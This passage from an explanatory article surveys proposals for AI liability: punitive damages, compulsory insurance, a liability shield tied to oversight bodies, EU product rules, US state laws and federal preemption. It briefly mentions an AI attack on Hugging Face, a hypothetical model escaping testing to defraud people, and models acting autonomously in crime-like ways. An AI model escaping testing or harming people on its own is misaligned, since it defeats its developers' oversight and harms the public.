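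*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), another of Trout's papers, raises several objections. Courts have never used punitive damages in this way, and doing so may violate the constitutional right to due process, which the Supreme Court relied on in *BMW v. Gore*. In the example above, the award would be 45 times the compensation, far above the 16 times that survived in the *Bullock* tobacco case. Small accidents that predict large ones may also be hard to find. Finally, juries would have to guess the odds, so their awards would send companies an unreliable signal. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, the right addition would be $45 million, and no expert could say with confidence which figure was correct.

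Weil concedes that the scheme would not work well if near misses were rare. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also accepted that companies might eliminate small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. He would therefore base the damages largely on how far preventing the small harm also prevents the large one. July's attack on Hugging Face suggests that near misses happen. But OpenAI heard about it from the victim, and a developer that expected to pay 45 times the damage would have a strong reason to keep the next one secret.

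The two law professors also disagree about whether strict liability is necessary. Weil argues that negligence law does not cover a failure that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite such a risk can itself be negligent, and that he has found no developer defending itself by calling its model's behaviour unpredictable. He adds that strict liability does not account for benefits to outsiders. For example, an open model that finds software flaws helps attackers but may help defenders more.

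### Insurance and the nuclear model

Compulsory insurance would make developers pay for risk through premiums, before any accident. Insurers can inspect a company, set conditions and refuse to cover it. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil also wants compulsory insurance, with more cover required for models with more dangerous capabilities.

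Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, reports that existing policies probably cover most of the small harms seen so far. These policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which leaves the economy largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe. He would require only a few major developers to buy insurance, and only for catastrophes. Ideally, these developers would own the insurer jointly, so that each had a stake in the others' safety. He would not let a developer insure itself through a subsidiary.

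Insurance can also make companies careless, because somebody else pays. Trout acknowledges that insurers in other industries have underpriced risks to win business and have encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to calculate premiums from. Even $20 billion of cover would pay for only 4% of a $500 billion harm.

Nuclear power offers a model for sharing larger losses. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of an American nuclear plant must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to about $160 million for each of its reactors. Together, the two layers cover roughly $16 billion, and Congress would decide how to handle any losses above that. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost the insurers about $71 million.

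*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), also by Trout, proposes similar rules for AI catastrophes. The developer would be strictly liable up to a cap, and nobody else would be liable. Victims would not have to work out which company in a long chain was at fault, and insurers could keep premiums affordable. Trout defends the cap by arguing that bankruptcy limits what a company pays anyway.

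That defence works only if the cap is close to what the company is worth. With a cap of $16 billion, the $50 billion company in the earlier example would have about 3% of the right incentive instead of 10%. Making only the developer liable would also protect a business that used the developer's model recklessly. Reactors are also easier to control than models, because each reactor has a licence, a fixed site and federal inspectors, while anyone can copy an open-weight model.

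For losses that no insurer could cover, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers a premium based on their risk. If a disaster left nobody to compensate, the premium would serve only as a tax on risk. Officials would have to estimate the same unknown odds as Weil's juries, but they could do it once for the whole industry and revise the estimate as evidence came in.

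### A shield in exchange for oversight

Ball thinks tort law should help to govern the use of AI but not the development of the most advanced models. His main concern is misuse by customers. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and Ball expects AI to become just as basic to the economy as the telephone. He imagines a world of people without higher intelligence, where someone finds a spring whose water makes people intelligent and sells the water. He asks whether the seller should be liable for everything anybody does with intelligence from then on.

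He also distrusts the process because most cases end in dismissal or settlement and set no precedent, and because juries without technical knowledge give very different awards for similar injuries. He fears that one bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their competition with China.

Under his alternative, a government commission would license several private oversight bodies. A developer could choose one, meet its safety standards and accept an audit each year. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort over a user's misuse of its models. The developer would lose that protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if it broke the rules. If the commission found that an oversight body had been negligent, it could revoke the body's licence, and every developer under that body would lose its protection. This is meant to discourage developers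 from choosing the most lenient body.

The shield would not affect consumer protection suits like those the states have brought against OpenAI, and it would not cover a developer's own tests. In April 2025, fifteen months before the Hugging Face attack, Ball wrote that OpenAI "could and likely should" be liable if a model escaped from testing and started defrauding people.

The comparison with a phone company has limits, because a chatbot may write the harmful advice itself and its developer may have software that flags the conversation. People could also dispute what counts as "misuse" in many cases. OpenAI says that Adam Raine broke its terms of use, so it might argue that a liability shield for misuse covered his death.

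Others would keep the courts in charge. Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the central problem that developers create risks for other people. Dickinson thinks general rules against fraud and carelessness have worked for new technologies for centuries (*Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). He warns that legislators who write special rules too early will guess wrong, and that the largest companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. Ramakrishnan adds that judges can already dismiss unreasonable misuse claims early by ruling that the developer had no duty to the victim.

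Earlier cases give two more reasons for caution. Facebook's outside auditor reported that the company's privacy controls worked during the period when the company learned about Cambridge Analytica. Unlike the vaccine law, Ball's plan has no fund for victims, so an injured person might only be able to claim from a criminal with no money. A commission might also hesitate to revoke a licence if that exposed half the industry to lawsuits, including companies that had done nothing wrong.

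Ramakrishnan agrees with Ball that lawsuits alone are not enough. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks, and give independent experts or officials the power to check, before anyone is hurt.

### The new European rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software sold after 9 December 2026 as a product. It covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury, but exempts free, open-source software that is not supplied as part of a business.

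Claimants also get help with evidence. *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (Narayanan and Potkewitz, 2024) describes the main tools in the 2022 proposal, which the final version kept. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove. This is nearly the reverse of the English presumption that Horizon was working properly. The company can still try to rebut either presumption, or argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

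The Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault, such as carelessness. It would have let courts presume a causal link between a company's breach of its duties and what its AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Fault-based claims therefore still depend on each country's own law.

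### American disclosure laws and liability bills

The main state laws on advanced AI require disclosure and do not compensate victims. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who report dangers and forbids false statements about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Ramakrishnan notes that both laws cover misuse by people as well as models that, acting on their own, do things that would be crimes if a person did them.

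Only the state can enforce these laws. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Penalties of this size will not deter a company worth billions. The laws may matter more for the evidence they produce, because developers can no longer protect themselves by saying nothing, and a plaintiff can compare a developer's published promises with what it did.

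California has also changed the rules for private claims. A 2025 law prevents developers and users of AI from arguing in their defence that the system acted autonomously, which would have ruled out Air Canada's argument about its chatbot. Another law lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation if they are harmed by violations of the state's rules on companion chatbots.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective design and missing warnings. A House Democrat released a draft bill in October 2026 that would also make it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Senator Cynthia Lummis has instead proposed partial immunity for developers who publish technical details about their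 models. The immunity would cover errors that arise when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use those models.

### Who gets to make the rules

In 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

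Congress then tried to combine preemption with federal rules. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats objected. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

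Senate negotiators have discussed a tougher bargain. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report that their bill would require developers to design against catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. In September the negotiators had not published any text and were still arguing about who should run the safety tests.

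The exact wording of a federal law could decide whether injured people can still sue. The House draft would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Ordinary negligence law applies to everyone and does not target AI, so claims like the Raines' would probably survive. A ban on state "requirements" would be riskier for plaintiffs, because in Rose Cipollone's case the Supreme Court treated an award of damages as a kind of requirement. Bommasani and colleagues note that weaker federal regulation overrode states' efforts to respond to smoking.

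### What the companies have asked for

AI companies have lobbied for different positions. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety precautions and let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. Anthropic first asked legislators to remove most of the enforcement that could happen before any harm occurred and rely on liability afterwards. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September and asked for the researchers' report at the same time.

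In March 2025 both OpenAI and Google asked the White House for federal rules that would override state laws on advanced AI. Google also argued that a developer often cannot see or control how its customers use a model, and so should not be responsible for their misuse. Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban on state laws and endorsed SB 53.

The companies and their backers have also paid for election campaigns. Leading the Future, a group that supports a single national policy on AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its funders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI regulation.

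A single national rule has advantages, since a developer cannot easily build a different model for each state. But cigarette makers also supported federal rules in 1997, in exchange for limits on lawsuits. The value of such a bargain to the public depends on how strict the federal rules are and whether injured people can still sue.
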